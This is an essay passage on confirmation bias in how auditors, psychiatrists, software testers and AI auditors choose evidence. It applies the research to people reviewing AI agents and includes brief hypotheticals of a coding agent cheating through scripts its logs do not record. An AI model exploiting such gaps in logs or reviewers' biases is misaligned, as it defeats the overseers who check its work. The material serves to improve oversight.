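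An auditor's first verdict may resemble either case. A brief impression that a run looks clean is like a position on the slider, while typing "pass" into a shared tracker is closer to announcing a decision, even if the auditor can still change the entry.

### Discomfort, confidence or forgetting

According to *dissonance theory*, which Festinger proposed in 1957, once people commit to an option, evidence against it creates an uncomfortable conflict, and supporting evidence helps reduce that conflict. Skipping an opposing article does not remove existing discomfort. The theory therefore fits the Munich students, who added supporting evidence without cutting back on opposing evidence, and the change after the laptop decision.

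In this theory, commitment to a decision triggers the bias. Jonas and colleagues add that the way people search can increase commitment, which they say the theory would not have predicted. If each summary reminds people of their decision and the reminders build up, the preference for supporting summaries should grow during the search, but they found no systematic change over the eight rounds. The dot experiments are also hard for the theory to explain, because people have little reason to defend a guess about dots.

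Confidence better explains the dot experiments. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically. In its model, a person who wants to minimise her expected chance of error should choose evidence neutrally when two possibilities are equally likely, and increasingly favour the likelier one as her belief grows stronger. Wanting to be right could therefore be enough to produce this preference. However, the model does not easily explain the slider studies, in which stronger leanings had no effect on search.

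The Munich students' equal confidence ratings are compatible with the dot results. Jonas and colleagues compared groups whose average ratings were near the top of the scale, using one rating taken after the search. Kaanders and colleagues took ratings before the second look and could compare the same person's more and less confident choices. Kaanders and colleagues did not measure commitment, so neither set of experiments shows whether confidence or commitment matters more.

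Kaanders and colleagues also offer a model in which people treat their own choice as extra evidence:

belief before the second look = (1 − *w*) × belief from the dots + *w* × belief of someone who knows only the choice

If people are right 70% of the time, someone who knows only the choice should be 70% sure that it is correct. With *w* at 0.3, a person who is 60% sure from the dots alone would start her second look 63% sure, because she counts her choice as new evidence although it came from the same dots. The model describes the tilt well, but largely because it also assumes that people look longer where they expect more dots.

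*Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to show that people can search for evidence in a biased way without wanting to defend a decision. In the model, a Bayesian reasoner uses each new piece of evidence to update two probabilities at once, that the claim is true and that the source is reliable. A reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50%.

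Suppose an auditor is 80% sure of a claim and 50% sure that a source is reliable. If the source contradicts the claim, both figures should fall, to 71% and 41%. The two beliefs also become connected, because the claim is now 57% likely if the source is reliable and 80% likely if it is not. No one could remember all such connections, so Pilgrim and colleagues assume that people store the two overall figures and forget the connection between them.

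The error is small at first and grows with repetition. After the same source has contradicted the claim five times, a reasoner with perfect memory would be 32% sure of the claim and 61% sure that the source is reliable. The forgetful reasoner has nearly abandoned the claim, at 36%, but is only 34% sure that the source that contradicted it is reliable.

This affects what she reads next because she expects to learn more from a source she trusts. When Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a choice between a supporting and an opposing source, a reasoner who forgot the connections much preferred the supporting one, while a reasoner who remembered them saw little difference. In an audit, the sources might be two detectors, and a reviewer who sincerely tries to pick the more informative one could keep returning to the detector that agrees with her.

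The model predicts more bias when people process information piece by piece than when they process it together. Pilgrim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments consistent with this, one with a mock election and one with a choice of restaurants, but both tested how people evaluated information rather than searched for it. The best available test with search is the second Munich experiment, where reading each statement before choosing the next did not reliably increase the bias. This is only weak evidence against the model because the groups were small and the summaries themselves contained information, so students who saw them one at a time were already processing information piece by piece.

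The change after the laptop decision is harder to explain by forgetting, since announcing a decision adds no evidence about the laptop. Distrust explains the dots result poorly too, because there was no source to distrust. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes another finding that distrust doesn't easily explain, that people choosing political information online spent longer on content they agreed with, regardless of the quality of its source. They might still have trusted the sources they agreed with more than those sources deserved.

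### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions if an experimenter changes one thing and holds the others constant:

| Explanation | Person announces a verdict but her belief stays the same | Person becomes more confident but no more committed | Person gets a record of how her beliefs depend on each source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dissonance and commitment | More bias | No change | No change |
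| Confidence | No change | More bias | No change |
| Forgotten connections | No change | More bias | Less bias |

To test whether committing to a verdict makes auditors look for support, researchers could give them all the same part of a transcript. Every auditor would privately estimate the probability that the agent had cheated, and half would also enter a verdict under their own name. The researchers would then record which file each auditor opened first. If the estimates showed that the two groups were equally confident, but only the auditors who had entered a verdict favoured files likely to support their view, commitment would be a likelier cause than confidence.

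Commitment and dissonance are harder to tell apart because dissonance theory already includes commitment. An experimenter could show committed reviewers either a supporting or a conflicting item before they choose what to inspect next. If discomfort drives the search, reviewers should seek support more after the conflicting item and less after the supporting one. If commitment drives it without discomfort, there is no clear reason to expect that difference.

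Another test would be to give reviewers a detector's verdict, which they can believe strongly without having a decision of their own to defend. Dissonance theory predicts that, at least until they endorse the verdict, they will prefer supporting evidence less strongly than reviewers who reached it themselves. If forgotten connections cause the bias, the two groups should show about the same preference when they believe the verdict equally strongly.

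## Do financial auditors and doctors seek support for their first judgment?

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, with no training in checking claims and no duty to find mistakes. Financial auditors and doctors have both the training and the duty, and some of them search differently. When psychiatrists could choose what else to learn about a patient, they asked for slightly more evidence against their first diagnosis than for it. But many still reached the wrong diagnosis, and in another experiment a third of the auditors relied on evidence that could not have revealed the error they were looking for.

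### The duty to doubt

A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain serious errors. Auditing standards require *professional scepticism*, which regulators generally describe as an attitude of questioning and assessing evidence critically. Inspectors often blame poor audits on a lack of it. Yet Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, point out that there is no clear agreement on what it is or how to measure it. Researchers usually count an auditor as more sceptical if she thinks errors are more likely or demands more evidence before she accepts the accounts. Nolder and Kadous warn that encouraging auditors to demand more evidence may make audits more expensive without making them better. Similarly, if the reviewer of the sorting function asked the agent for three more summaries,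 she would have more evidence but would learn almost nothing from it.

Nolder and Kadous divide scepticism into a sceptical mindset and a sceptical attitude. The mindset is a way of thinking that is open to evidence, including contrary evidence, and examines it critically. The attitude is what an auditor believes and feels about a particular claim, such as a fear that the evidence for it is too thin. Nolder and Kadous expect each to influence the other. An auditor could have the attitude without the mindset, for example if she strongly suspects one error and looks only for signs of it.

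Auditors' duty to doubt makes confirmation bias hard to detect in them. If an auditor's first verdict is that an account balance is correct, confirmation bias would lead her to look for evidence that it is correct, while her duty to doubt would lead her to look for evidence of error. If her first verdict is that the balance is wrong, both would lead her to look for evidence of error, and an observer couldn't tell which had influenced her choice. A good experiment therefore needs some auditors who start from each verdict.

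### Whose word the auditor starts from

O'Reilly, Reisch and Leitch (2017), in *Do experienced auditors have a bias for confirmatory audit evidence?*, gave 97 experienced auditors a routine audit task and early information about an account balance. The information came from either the client's chief financial officer or a partner in an audit firm, and it either supported the balance or did not. The researchers expected the auditors to form a belief from this information and then choose evidence to confirm it.

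Auditors chose more confirming evidence when information supporting the balance came from the partner than when it came from the CFO. When the information came from the CFO, they chose more confirming evidence after bad news than after good news.

One explanation is that auditors considered how far they could trust each source. A CFO usually wants the auditor to accept the accounts, so his admission of a problem is much more credible than his assurance that there is none. A partner has less reason to make the client's figures look good. However, auditors may also have followed the partner out of deference, and after the CFO's bad news, both their duty to doubt and their first belief gave them reason to look for problems. The results also compare groups with each other, and one group can choose more confirming evidence than another while still choosing mostly disconfirming evidence.

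An auditor of an AI system may likewise search hard for failures after a developer tells her that the model is safe, but less hard after her own team leader says the same. That is reasonable if the team leader has checked the model independently, but not if he is only repeating what the developer told him, because then she has no new evidence that the model is safe.

Wason's card problem tests more directly whether auditors know which evidence could prove a claim wrong. *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Cognitive Performance in a Hypothesis Testing Task*, a conference paper, presented the problem as an audit case. In it, 78 audit students and 85 practising auditors decided what evidence they needed to test a claim by a company's management. Some received a prompt to be sceptical, some a prompt designed to make them look for cheating, some both and some neither.

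The scepticism prompt improved the students' choices but not the auditors', and the cheating prompt had no significant effect on either group. Practising auditors may already be sceptical enough that a reminder adds nothing, or their habits may be too settled for a reminder to change. The result fits both explanations, which have opposite implications for training. Auditors who described themselves as more self-confident did worse, while those who described themselves as independent in judgment and keen to learn did better.

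### More evidence from a faulty source

An auditor can collect nothing but support without wanting any. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* describes an experiment with 81 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who had about three and a half years' experience on average. They read about a company that builds automated production systems under contracts lasting a year or more. The company counts part of each contract's price as revenue before the work is finished, according to how much of the work it has done. In simplified form:

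share of work done = costs so far / (costs so far + costs still to come)

In an invented example, a company has a contract worth $10 million. It has spent $3 million and will have to spend another $3 million, so the work is half done and the company should record $5 million in revenue. If its engineers leave $1 million of future costs out of their report, the work appears three-fifths done and the company records $6 million. An auditor who compares the report with the accounts will find that they agree, because both omit the $1 million. Checking more such reports against the accounts won't reveal the omissions either.

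The auditors read in the case that the lead engineer had skipped a step and that the cost reports were therefore incomplete. They then considered whether testing a larger sample of the same reports would be enough. Of the 79 auditors who took a position, 26 (33%) said it would. In a follow-up with 14 managers, who averaged nine years in the profession, four said the same. Five audit partners whom the researchers consulted all said it would not, and partners were surprised that so many auditors disagreed. Several suggested that some auditors enlarge samples out of routine.

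That routine is often sound. If the engineers had included every cost but sometimes made arithmetic mistakes, an auditor who redid the calculation for more contracts would find more of them. A larger sample helps when the errors are visible in the material and the auditor has not yet looked at enough of it.

The auditors also chose between two other tests. *Vouching* meant checking the estimate against documents from outside parties, such as subcontractors, and *confirming* meant asking the customer to verify the whole estimate of remaining costs. For some auditors, the engineer had ignored documents from subcontractors, which either test would reveal, but vouching took less work. For the others, he had failed to check his estimates with project supervisors. Outside documents don't contain the supervisors' estimates, so confirming was the better test.

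| What the engineer failed to use | Better test | Auditors who chose vouching | Auditors who chose confirming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subcontractors' documents | Vouching | 22 | 19 |
| Project supervisors' estimates | Confirming | 24 | 14 |

The auditors' choice of test hardly depended on what was missing. If they had matched the test to the omission, vouching would have been much more popular in the first row than in the second, but it was slightly less popular. The researchers think that auditors fell back on vouching in the second case because examining documents is what they do most often.

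Afterwards, all the auditors read a two-page tutorial on three kinds of evidence: accurate evidence, which needs no correction; noisy evidence, which needs a larger sample; and biased evidence, which needs a new source. When asked which kind of evidence they needed to audit a biased process, 94% answered correctly. The auditors then judged the case again. Some had seen test results from the faulty reports, which falsely supported the company's figures. In their first judgment, 26 auditors had thought a larger sample was enough. Among these, eight of the 14 who had not seen the test results changed their minds, but none of the 12 who had seen them did.

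That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. Favourable results may have made the original mistake harder to correct, but they had not made it more common, since 12 of the 44 auditors who saw them made it, compared with 14 of the 35 who did not see them. The auditors who made the mistake in the two groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers could assign people to see the results but not to make the mistake.

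The experiment did not measure whether auditors wanted support for a first verdict. But an auditor who keeps sampling a source that cannot produce evidence against her verdict will get support whether or not she wants it, and she may feel thorough as the agreeing results accumulate.

The same problem arises with logs. Suppose a coding agent's logs record every command the agent types, but not what happens inside the scripts it starts. A reviewer has read five logs without finding any cheating. Reading fifty more could reveal cheating that is rare, but not cheating that happens inside the scripts. To check for that, she needs a source outside the logs, such as a comparison of the files before and after the run, or the server's own record of network traffic.

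### What auditors open on a screen

In *Do Higher-Ranking Auditors Behave More Skeptically?*, Grohnert, Meuwissen and colleagues recorded what auditors opened, whereas auditors in the experiment with cost reports were asked what they would do. They gave 166 auditors from three offices of one large firm a case based on a real audit that the firm later wished it had handled differently. Two customers owed the client large sums, and the auditors had to judge how likely each was to pay.

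The screen showed 20 closed boxes. Four contained the client's own work on the debts, which was superficial. One customer said it had mislaid the invoice and promised to pay at once. Nobody had contacted the other customer, and the client's CFO had only looked at that customer's website. Six boxes contained the two customers' financial statements, which showed that the customer promising to pay was losing cash while the other was healthy. The remaining ten boxes were unhelpful. Software recorded which boxes each auditor opened, in what order and for how long.

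On average, the auditors opened 64% of the boxes and spent about as long on the client's work as on the financial statements. Those who opened more boxes or spent longer on the statements tended to judge the customers more accurately, but the correlations were weak (0.25 and 0.20).

| | Associates (most junior) | Seniors | Managers and partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes opened | 53% | 74% | 60% |
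| Match with the order on the screen (1 = identical) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy: how much likelier they thought the healthy customer was to pay, in percentage points | 7.8 | 22.5 | 12.8 |

Managers and partners spent about as much time on the boxes as seniors did, but followed the layout of the screen more closely. Grohnert and colleagues suggest that they relied more on routine. They may also have been out of practice, because seniors more often prepare this kind of work themselves. Accuracy differed significantly across the three ranks taken together, although no difference between two particular ranks reached the usual 5% threshold. (The paper is an unfinished draft, and its introduction credits associates with the most extensive search, which its own results contradict.)

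Auditors also answered questions about their firm's *learning culture*, meaning whether people could discuss mistakes openly and ask "why" regardless of rank. Among managers and partners, those who described a more supportive culture spent more of their time on the financial statements relative to the client's own work. They also tended to follow the screen order less closely, but their judgments were not clearly more accurate. These auditors were not randomly assigned to a culture, and those who search carefully may see their workplace differently. The researchers also made many comparisons and counted some differences as significant at a looser threshold than usual, so the link with culture is tentative and needs further research.

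Auditors who scored higher on a questionnaire designed to measure scepticism as a personality trait opened slightly fewer boxes and made slightly less accurate judgments. Nolder and Kadous had already criticised this questionnaire for being too general. Whether someone agrees that "learning is exciting", one of its items, is a weak guide to which document they will open in a particular audit. In the card study too, overall scores on the questionnaire did not predict how well practising auditors chose evidence, although they did for students.

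Grohnert and colleagues' data show how much attention auditors gave to the client's account of itself when better evidence was one click away. A reviewer who divides her time evenly between an AI agent's report and the record of its actions is making a similar choice. The researchers did not ask the auditors for a verdict before the search, so the data can't show whether they sought evidence to support a first judgment.

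### Psychiatrists with a wrong first diagnosis

The closest match to the experiments on selective exposure comes from medicine. Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a description of a 65-year-old man who had arrived at hospital after a suspected overdose of sleeping pills. He said he had often been sad for some time. Participants chose either severe depression or Alzheimer's disease as a preliminary diagnosis. The correct answer was Alzheimer's, but the researchers had written the case to suggest depression. Depression was the choice of 97% of the psychiatrists and 95% of the students.

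They could then request any of 12 further items about the patient, one at a time. Each item had a short summary that showed which diagnosis it favoured. Six favoured Alzheimer's and six favoured depression. The summaries were equally persuasive for both diagnoses, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression. After reading the items they had requested, participants gave a final diagnosis and recommended treatment.

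Psychiatrists requested an average of 4.6 items against their first diagnosis and 3.8 in favour of it. Students requested 4.1 against and 3.9 in favour. Mendel and colleagues called a search confirming if it included more supporting than conflicting items, disconfirming if it included fewer, and balanced if the numbers were equal.

| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Final diagnosis wrong | Students | Final diagnosis wrong |
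| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirming | 10 (13%) | 70% | 19 (25%) | 63% |
| Balanced | 32 (43%) | 47% | 33 (44%) | 27% |
| Disconfirming | 33 (44%) | 27% | 23 (31%) | 26% |

The psychiatrists' mistakes affected the treatment they recommended in the case. Of those who reached the right diagnosis, 93% recommended a drug for dementia, compared with none of those who settled on depression.

Mendel and colleagues emphasise the high error rate after confirming searches. But going by their percentages, only seven of the 31 psychiatrists who reached a wrong final diagnosis had searched this way. The other 24 had requested at least as many items against depression as for it, so favouring evidence for depression does not explain most of the errors. These 24 may have read the evidence for Alzheimer's and discounted it, or stopped before they had seen enough. People who requested six items or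 fewer were less accurate than those who requested more, which fits the second explanation. The "balanced" group also combines very different searches, from one item on each side to all 12 items.

People chose their own searches, so the error rates don't prove that the type of search caused the mistakes. A psychiatrist who already doubted that the patient was depressed had a reason both to read about Alzheimer's and to diagnose it. The dot experiments had the same problem.

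Nearly everyone in the experiment started with the wrong diagnosis, so looking for contrary evidence could do little harm. Mendel and colleagues acknowledge that it might do harm in ordinary practice. Suppose that doctors get 10 of 100 first diagnoses wrong, and that the psychiatrists' error rates apply to them. Doctors who looked for confirming evidence would keep seven of the ten wrong diagnoses, while those who looked for contrary evidence would keep about three. That advantage would disappear if the doctors who looked for contrary evidence also abandoned five of the 90 correct diagnoses. The experiment gives almost no information about how often that happens, since only two psychiatrists and four students began with the right diagnosis.

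Psychiatrists with less experience more often looked for evidence that supported their first judgment (the correlation was −0.30), which suggests that experience helped with the search. But the overall difference in how psychiatrists and students searched could be due to chance, and psychiatrists' final judgments were wrong slightly more often (41% against 36%).

Training may not be the main reason these groups searched more fairly than the Munich students who chose articles about health insurance. Between 57% and 71% of the articles those students requested supported their decision. The corresponding share was 45% for the psychiatrists and 49% for medical students, who had far less experience. The subject may have mattered more, because people can have long-standing opinions about what health insurance should cover, but nobody had a stake in whether an invented patient was depressed.

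### When professionals have to think of the question

Half of the items on Mendel and colleagues' list mentioned Alzheimer's disease, so the psychiatrists didn't have to think of that alternative or work out what evidence would point to it. The participants in *On the use of positive test strategies* had no such list. In that study, 83 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists read two written cases, gave their diagnostic ideas and came up with questions to test them. They produced more confirming than disconfirming questions, by about one and a half standard deviations, which is a very large difference for a psychological experiment. Supervisors considered more alternative diagnoses than less experienced clinicians did.

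Those questions may have been reasonable. Asking a patient who may be depressed whether he has lost interest in things he used to enjoy is a positive test, and a "no" would count against depression. But a clinician who asks only about depression is unlikely to discover the patient's memory problems.

The contrast between the two experiments suggests that professionals are fairly willing to look at contrary evidence when someone else has labelled it, but less likely to come up with it on their own. Similarly, with the cost reports, auditors more often chose the right test when the case named the overlooked documents than when they had to work out where to find the missing judgment. But no experiment here gave the same professionals the same case both with and without a list, so the differences could also come from the cases or from how researchers classified the questions.

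### What written cases leave out

The auditing cases share the psychiatrists' problem of having a mistake built in. The cost reports were faulty, and Grohnert and colleagues started from an audit that had gone badly. Such cases can show whether people notice mistakes, but not how much time they would waste, or how many sound accounts they would question, if they searched this sceptically in their everyday work.

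Experiments also remove a risk that auditors can face at work when they express doubt. Grohnert and colleagues cite two studies in which partners gave poor evaluations to staff whose scepticism turned up no significant problem. High stakes can push professionals to look for contrary evidence. Ricchiute's University of Notre Dame paper *To Restate or Not Restate* describes audit firms' own investigators looking for disconfirming evidence when a client might have to correct its published accounts.

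The cases also leave out colleagues. In practice, a manager might stop a senior auditor who proposes a larger sample of faulty reports, although four of the 14 managers would have agreed with her. Psychiatrists can normally examine the patient, consider more than two diagnoses and change their minds over several days, but they often have less time for each decision than the experiment allowed.

Auditors of AI systems seldom have a list on which half the items point to the failure they overlooked. They have to think of a possibility, such as a hidden script or a copied answer, before they can look for it. In this respect, they are more like the clinicians who wrote their own questions than the psychiatrists who chose from 12 summaries.

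## How do people who test software and AI models choose further test cases?

Software testers have to create their own evidence by thinking of an input, running the program on it and comparing the result with what should have happened. If someone testing an ordering program never thinks to try an order with no items, she won't learn how the program handles one.

### Testing what the specification describes

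*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested software. They tended to test only the functions in the program's specification, the written description of what it should do. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) reviews the group's laboratory studies together with studies of more natural testing tasks. Testers ran about four times as many tests designed to show that the program worked as tests that challenged it. *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, a later family of experiments, also found a clear bias toward tests meant to show that the program worked, and the bias grew stronger when testers were short of time.

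A ratio of four to one doesn't by itself show that people test badly. The specification usually covers what most users will do, so a fault there can harm many people, and tests of described behaviour can still reveal faults. In the Python experiment, the test that could expose the billing error, a charge followed by an equal refund, checked required behaviour. The bias is a problem when the faults lie in behaviour the specification leaves out.

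Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found a strong positive test bias in every condition, though it was somewhat weaker among more expert testers and among testers with more complete specifications. In some cases, it was stronger when the program contained errors. A second study had testers talk aloud as they worked and found that the specification drove their hypotheses.

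That may explain why a fuller specification helps. If it includes a rule that the program must reject negative quantities, the tester doesn't have to think of trying one. But the improvement can also depend on how researchers classify the tests. In *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues call testers confirmatory if they design relatively more tests that are consistent with the specification than tests that are not. By this definition, trying a negative quantity counts as confirmatory if the specification mentions negative quantities and disconfirmatory if it doesn't. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of bias for testers who tried the same inputs.

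According to the 1993 review, skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one to test against, and they still favoured positive tests. An auditor of an AI model may likewise favour tests that fit the developer's description of it. If the developer advertises a model that answers medical questions in English and Spanish, those are the obvious languages to test, although patients may well write to it in Polish.

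### Logic puzzles and faulty code

In *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality*, Calikli and Bener (2013) examined whether confirmation bias leads to worse software, which counting tests doesn't show. They gave developers Wason's number task and a set of problems based on his four-card task. They then used the results to predict which parts of the developers' software contained defects, with five datasets from two companies. The predictions were as good as those based on measurements of the code or on how much people had changed it.

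Developers' performance on number puzzles predicts defects as well as the code does. But developers who do badly on the puzzles may also write worse code, so the result doesn't show that they missed defects because they chose tests poorly.

Calikli and Bener (2015), in *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, used the same kind of puzzles with 156 software engineers from seven companies and 18 doctoral candidates. They scaled each person's results, such as how often she tried sets of numbers that didn't fit the rule, and combined them into a single score:

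bias score = distance of her results from the ideal / distance of the worst results from the ideal

Scores range from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst). Participants with good logical reasoning and hypothesis-testing skills had lower scores, as expected, since the score comes from reasoning problems. Calikli and Bener also describe an earlier finding that developers who rarely tried sets that didn't fit the rule were more inclined to choose tests meant to show that their code worked. In interviews about three project groups, the researchers learned that the two groups with better scores routinely wrote tests meant to break their code. Three groups are too few to show whether this routine improved the scores, but a manager can introduce a routine more easily than change how people reason.

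The evidence on whether experience reduces bias conflicts. Calikli and Bener found no significant difference between experienced and less experienced engineers in their earlier research. They also cite Teasley's group as finding that experienced testers are as biased as novices, but Teasley and colleagues themselves report that expertise reduced the bias in part. Calikli and Bener used card puzzles, while Teasley's group had people test actual software. Years of testing may teach someone to try invalid input without making her better at card puzzles, just as people in the card experiments did better when the rule was about beer drinkers than when it was about vowels. The experiments with actual software are therefore better evidence of how testers choose test cases.

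### Explaining a model's failures

People who study AI models often start from a surprising output. *What Did My AI Learn?*, by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, describes data scientists' work as *sensemaking*, in which they gradually build a mental picture of how a model behaves. The framework has four phases: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. A data scientist might notice a caption that calls a wolf a dog, gather similar pictures, suspect that the model ignores the background and then look for pictures that test the suspicion. Choosing evidence matters most in the last phase, but the pictures she gathers earlier determine which suspicions occur to her.

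The researchers asked ten data scientists to choose an image-captioning model using AIFinnity, a tool they had designed around the framework. They found that its workflow reflected how the participants thought, and that participants used it to discover and validate diverse behaviours. But the tool may have led participants through the framework's phases, so the match would be stronger evidence if they had used their own tools.

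In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues checked whether people's explanations of a model's failures were true. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and ran two *slice discovery* algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, which look for groups of similar photos on which a model does badly. Fifteen computer science students with some background in machine learning each saw 12 groups of 20 photos. Red borders marked the photos in which the model had missed the object. For each group, the student described the kind of photo the model seemed to fail on, such as "broccoli on pizza", and selected the photos that matched.

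The researchers then looked for a new sample of photos that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on that sample was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photos of the object. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of those 136 (51%) were correct.

| Source of the 20 photos | Photos that fit the student's description, on average | Correct descriptions |
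| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of the model's misses | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

The only statistically significant difference in correctness was between Domino and the random sample. Students found both algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random ones, and their descriptions fit more of the photos. But descriptions that fit most of the photos were not more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the algorithms' groups.

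This happens because the algorithms look for similar photos that the model got wrong. Suppose that the model misses 30% of all broccoli photos, and also 30% of the 200 that show broccoli on pizza. An algorithm can then fill a group of 20 from the 60 pizza photos that the model missed. Every photo in the group fits "broccoli on pizza", even though the model misses broccoli on pizza no more often than broccoli in general.

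An auditor could discover this by looking at 20 pizza photos that nobody had chosen because the model failed on them. The model would find the broccoli in about 14 of them, so this positive test would prove her wrong. She would learn nothing from asking for 20 more *misses* with pizza in them. Similarly, someone who suspects that an agent cheats whenever a task has a tight time limit needs to read a fair sample of transcripts from runs with tight limits, including those that no detector flagged.

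The students couldn't make such a check, because the researchers had fixed the 20 photos in advance. Several wanted to see how the model performed on more examples, and one wanted to retrieve other images to see how good the description was. The experiment therefore shows how people interpret failures that an algorithm has selected for them, and how often they will be wrong if they stop there, but not which photos they would have chosen next. Better tools might not lead them to the right photos. Johnson and colleagues write that most existing ways of helping people check a hypothesis favour examples similar to those that already support it. They propose retrieving "counter-evidence" instead, which they think may reduce confirmation bias, but their experiment didn't test this.

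The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each of the 40 groups from the two algorithms. All three gave the same description for a quarter of these groups, and each gave a different one for 30%. Two auditors who receive the same flagged failures may therefore run quite different tests, which is useful if they compare their findings.

### How wide is the failure?

A description that passed the researchers' check could still be too narrow. The description "broccoli on pizza" would count as correct even if the model missed broccoli in every cooked dish. To find out how far a failure extends, an auditor has to test inputs that differ from the one that first failed.

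Suppose a model sorts reviews into positive and negative but ignores words such as "not" and "nobody". An auditor notices that it labels "The food was not bad" as negative. She tries the same phrase about a hotel, a film and eight other things, and the model gets all ten wrong. She reports that it misreads "not bad". Like the auditor who asked only about children's doses, she can't discover the wider problem this way, because all her tests use the same phrase.

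| Sentence | Correct label | Model's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The food was not bad | Positive | Negative |
| The hotel was not bad | Positive | Negative |
| The food was bad | Negative | Negative |
| The food was not good | Negative | Positive |
| Nobody disliked the food | Positive | Negative |

She would learn much more from the last three sentences. The model gets the answer right when she removes "not" but still gets it wrong when she replaces "bad" with "good", so "not" seems to be the problem. The model also gets the last sentence wrong, though it contains neither word, which suggests that the model has trouble with negation in general.

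An auditor who reports only that a model mislabels "not bad" can miss most of its mistakes. Suppose that 900 of 10,000 reviews contain a negation, that 50 of those contain "not bad", and that the model mislabels all 900. Her report then covers one mistake in 18. Reading random reviews would eventually show her that the model mislabels other negations too, but only 850 of the 9,950 reviews without "not bad" contain one, so she would have to read eight for an even chance of finding it. Changing "not bad" to "not good" in a review would show her the same thing in a single test.

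A tester can change each word of a five-word sentence in turn. An agent's run with a long prompt and sixty tool calls has far too many parts to change one by one, so she needs some idea of which are likely to matter.

### What experienced auditors try next

Some auditing tools make it easy to keep testing cases similar to the first failure. In AdaTest, a tool for testing language models, a second language model suggests new tests similar to those the auditor already has. The auditor discards invalid suggestions, judges the tested model's answers and sorts the tests into topics. An auditor who starts with "not bad" may therefore get many similar sentences. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues point out in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) that users couldn't tell what the tool treated as similar or steer it towards their own interests, and that its suggestions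 were likely to lack diversity.

AdaTest++, an extended version of AdaTest, lets auditors ask for particular tests in plain language. It also shows a tree of the topics covered so far, with the number of passed and failed tests in each. Auditors can mark an answer "Not Sure", which sends the test to a separate folder, so they can work out what counts as a failure before committing to a verdict.

The researchers watched six experts use an early version to audit a model that labelled text as positive or negative. All had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They spent 20 minutes looking for failures from scratch and another 20 building on failures the researchers showed them.

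The experts relied heavily on what they already knew about how language models fail. One recalled research showing that models handle negation badly, which would have helped the auditor of "not bad". Another asked for a list of controversial topics from Reddit and for sarcastic film reviews. When clearly positive and clearly negative statements produced no failures, one expert asked for "slightly positive" ones. Another wanted negative sentences that contained positive words. Unlike several people in the Python experiment, who reran checks that had passed, the experts followed a passed test with a harder one.

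Like the computer scientists without a specification, these experts had to decide for themselves what to test. They drew on a list of ways models go wrong, rather than inventing a list of things the program should do, as the computer scientists had. The experts' list is probably more useful to an auditor, but the comparison is loose because Rastogi and colleagues had asked the experts to find failures. An expert who had first told a colleague that the model was fine might have searched differently.

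The researchers then turned the experts' strategies into templates for requests and gave the tool to people working in industry, who audited GPT-3 and a commercial sentiment model. Both models are old, so the specific failures matter less than how people found them. Rastogi and colleagues report that the participants found failures in 26 topics across the two tasks, including some that earlier audits had under-reported. The search was broad, but the number of topics doesn't show how many failures the participants missed or how far each one extended.

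The tree of topics could help with both problems if auditors read it carefully. A topic with many failures attracts attention, but the count also depends on how many tests the auditor has written for that topic. If she finds twelve failures under "negation" and one under "sarcasm", that may be only because she wrote twelve negation tests and one sarcasm test. She already knows that the model has trouble with negation, so a second sarcastic review would probably teach her more than a thirteenth review containing negation.

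## What do people check after an AI system has given its answer?

The experts who audited the sentiment model had to decide for themselves where it might fail. Someone who checks a single answer from an AI system already has that answer, often with reasons for it, and knows that the system is usually right. Her first verdict therefore comes from the system she is checking.

### Deferring and confirming

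Suppose a model says that a spoken agreement to sell a house in England is binding because both sides agreed on a price and shook hands. This is wrong, since a contract to sell land has to be in writing. A reviewer could miss the error through *deference*, accepting the answer because she trusts the model more than herself. She could also miss it through *confirmation*, where she keeps checking but chooses pages she expects to agree with the model. For example, she might look up whether an agreed price helps to make a contract, find that it does, and become more confident in the answer.

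| | If she is deferring | If she is confirming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much she opens | Little, and less the more she trusts the source | Possibly as much as someone with no verdict |
| What she opens next | Whatever is required or easiest to reach, whichever side it favours | Something she expects to support the answer |
| If she learns that the source is unreliable | She checks much more | She still favours support for as long as she believes the answer |

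The reviewer has made no decision of her own to defend, so commitment, which may have driven the Munich students' search, should matter less here. But the model's reasons can also influence what she checks. She may look up the price and the handshake only because the answer mentioned them. An experimenter could test this by showing some reviewers the verdict without the reasons. If those reviewers no longer favoured supporting pages, the reasons had been influencing what reviewers looked up.

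### Operators and their gauges

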